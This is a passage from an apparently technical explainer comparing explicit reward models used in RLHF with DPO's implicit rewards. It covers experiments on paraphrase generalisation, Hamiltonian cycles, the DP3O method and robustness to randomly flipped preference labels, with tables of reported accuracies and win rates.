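With δ at 1 and beta at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the new policy does so at most once in about 45 million, even though it judges answers perfectly.

They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes through a network that visit every point exactly once. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The team trained explicit and implicit reward models from Pythia 1B on pairs of valid and invalid routes. On new networks, the explicit model ranked 98.0% of pairs correctly and the implicit model 99.3%. But when the team had the implicit model write routes, none were valid.

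### Exact words and hidden states

Razin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of implicit rewards to their dependence on exact wording. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal state *h* after the whole response. If those states stay fixed, one training step on a pair changes the score of some other response *ȳ* to a prompt *x̄* in proportion to

$$h(\bar x,\bar y)\cdot\big(h(x,y_c) - h(x,y_r)\big)$$

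In a reward model, responses with similar meanings tend to have similar internal states, so raising the score of one also raises the scores of its paraphrases. An implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and how it changes depends on which tokens the responses share. Suppose a model is trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", each a single token. If its internal states are fixed, the update changes only the scores of those two tokens. "Sure" and "Nope" keep equal implicit rewards however long training lasts, so the model has no basis for ranking one above the other. In longer responses, an update can lower the reward of a good paraphrase.

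In one experiment, a team trained four small models to score agreement with a statement above disagreement, using four fixed phrasings of each. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked those responses perfectly. When the team reworded the responses, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

Ordinary preference data gave less extreme results. The team trained explicit and implicit versions of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, first on UltraFeedback and then on maths problems. The table shows the average share of pairs each version ranked correctly.

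| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | New pairs from the same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

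Explicit reward models did better when the wording changed, and implicit ones did as well or better when the subject changed. The evidence for an implicit advantage comes only from the third row, because both kinds scored close to chance in the last row. Razin and colleagues leave explaining that advantage to future work. They did rule out two other possible causes of the implicit models' weakness, the reference model and the use of internal states from the middle of a response.

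Explicit models also left wider gaps between the scores of different responses, after adjustment for scale, which should speed up reinforcement learning.

### How far the two explanations conflict

Swamy and colleagues mainly try to explain why RLHF produces better policies than DPO, while Razin and colleagues compare how accurately two kinds of reward model rank responses. They disagree little about policies. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing good responses may help explain why DPO falls behind RLHF, and suggest DPO's dependence on exact wording as another cause.

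They do disagree about why implicit rewards rank held-out pairs less accurately. Swamy and colleagues think it is because the implicit model has to learn a more complicated object. The proof about judging without writing does not settle this, because it shows only that a suitable policy exists, not how many examples a network needs to find one. The Hamiltonian cycle test is stronger evidence against their explanation, since the implicit model learned from the same examples and did slightly better, but it is a single artificial task.

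Some of the evidence fits both explanations. ROUGE rewards shared words, so a scorer that depends on exact wording is at no disadvantage there, and both explanations predict that the gap will close. Training policies with both methods on a task like finding Hamiltonian cycles would distinguish the explanations better. The wording of a cycle hardly varies, but finding one is much harder than checking it. If the two-stage policy did better on that task, dependence on wording could not be the reason.

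### Giving DPO the reward model's probabilities

If a separate scorer is part of the advantage, DPO might benefit from one without sampling any new responses. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a method called DP3O. It fits an explicit reward model to the dataset, uses it to estimate the probability that each chosen response really is the better one, and trains the policy towards that probability instead of towards certainty. With *p̂* as the estimate, the target is

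$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

Setting α to 1 gives ordinary DPO. If the reward model estimates the chance at 70% and α is 0.5, the target is 85%, and the loss is lowest when the margin between the implicit rewards is ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73. Ordinary DPO would keep widening that margin indefinitely. The reward model thus provides information about which preferences are weak, which a single label per pair does not.

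The team compared the methods on about 4,700 single-turn prompts from HH-RLHF. The policy was a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, and the reward model started from the same checkpoint and was trained on the same preference pairs. Each win rate is the average of two comparisons, one against the SFT model's responses and one against the chosen responses in the dataset.

| Method | Average win rate | Training time |
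|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

DP3O closed half of the gap between DPO and iterative DPO in a little over half the time. Zhang and colleagues call DP3O's and iterative DPO's performance comparable, but iterative DPO led by almost five points, as much as DP3O led DPO. Iterative DPO took the lead only after all three rounds, each of which used a third of the prompts. Its win rate was 41.2% after the first round and 61.8% after the second.

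They also ran iterative DPO with the policy's implicit reward as the labeller, and a version of DP3O that wrote new responses each round. Together, these runs separate the effects of the scorer and of the new responses:

| | Fixed responses | New responses each round |
|---|---|---|
| No separate reward model | 63.3% | 66.8% |
| Reward model's probabilities | 68.0% | 74.3% |

New responses alone added 3.5 points, the separate reward model alone added 4.7, and the two together added 11.0. In this experiment, at least, neither explains the whole advantage of the longer route, and each adds more when the other is present.

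Zhang and colleagues suggest that the explicit model does better because it is less able to fit noise. To test this, they replaced the labels in HH-RLHF with random ones and trained both kinds of reward model on a 1.4-billion-parameter network. The implicit model memorised the random labels almost perfectly, while the explicit model did no better than guessing. The implicit model's final layer has about 103 million parameters, compared with about 2,000 in the explicit model's. The difference is one of degree, though, because explicit models can also overfit, as InstructGPT's did.

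A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model judged the main comparison, and the paper is inconsistent about whether this model also labelled the training pairs. Because the judge is an explicit reward model built on the Bradley–Terry assumption, it may be biased towards policies that learned from another model of that type, and human judges might see a smaller difference.

The improvement over DPO was smaller with larger models and other judges. After training on UltraFeedback, Mistral 7B had a length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 17.6% with DP3O and 15.1% with DPO, while Llama 3 8B had 19.3% with DP3O and 18.2% with DPO. The DPO figures came from an earlier paper, so these comparisons are less controlled. Both methods made both models worse at grade-school maths than their SFT versions, though the decline was smaller with DP3O.

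### When the labels are bad

The longer method, which trains a reward model first, relies on that model being right more often than not about responses that nobody has labelled. Zhang and colleagues flipped labels at random to test how much error the method could tolerate.

| Labels flipped | DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
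| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

With 45% of labels flipped, a response that people prefer 80% of the time wins only 53% of its recorded comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.12. When the gap is that small, a reward model can easily learn an accidental pattern instead of the real preference.

Iterative DPO then makes the mistake worse because it treats the reward model's ranking as certain. After three rounds, the policy beat the original SFT model only 17% of the time. Random scores would probably have left it nearer 50%, so the reward model seems to have consistently given worse responses higher scores. DP3O avoided the collapse because the reward model's probabilities are close to 50% when its ranking is uncertain, and such probabilities barely change the policy.

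A 45% error rate is extreme, nearly three times the 16% that the researchers' disagreements over Reddit summaries could imply. With 30% of labels flipped, iterative DPO still beat DPO by five points, but it had fallen behind DP3O.
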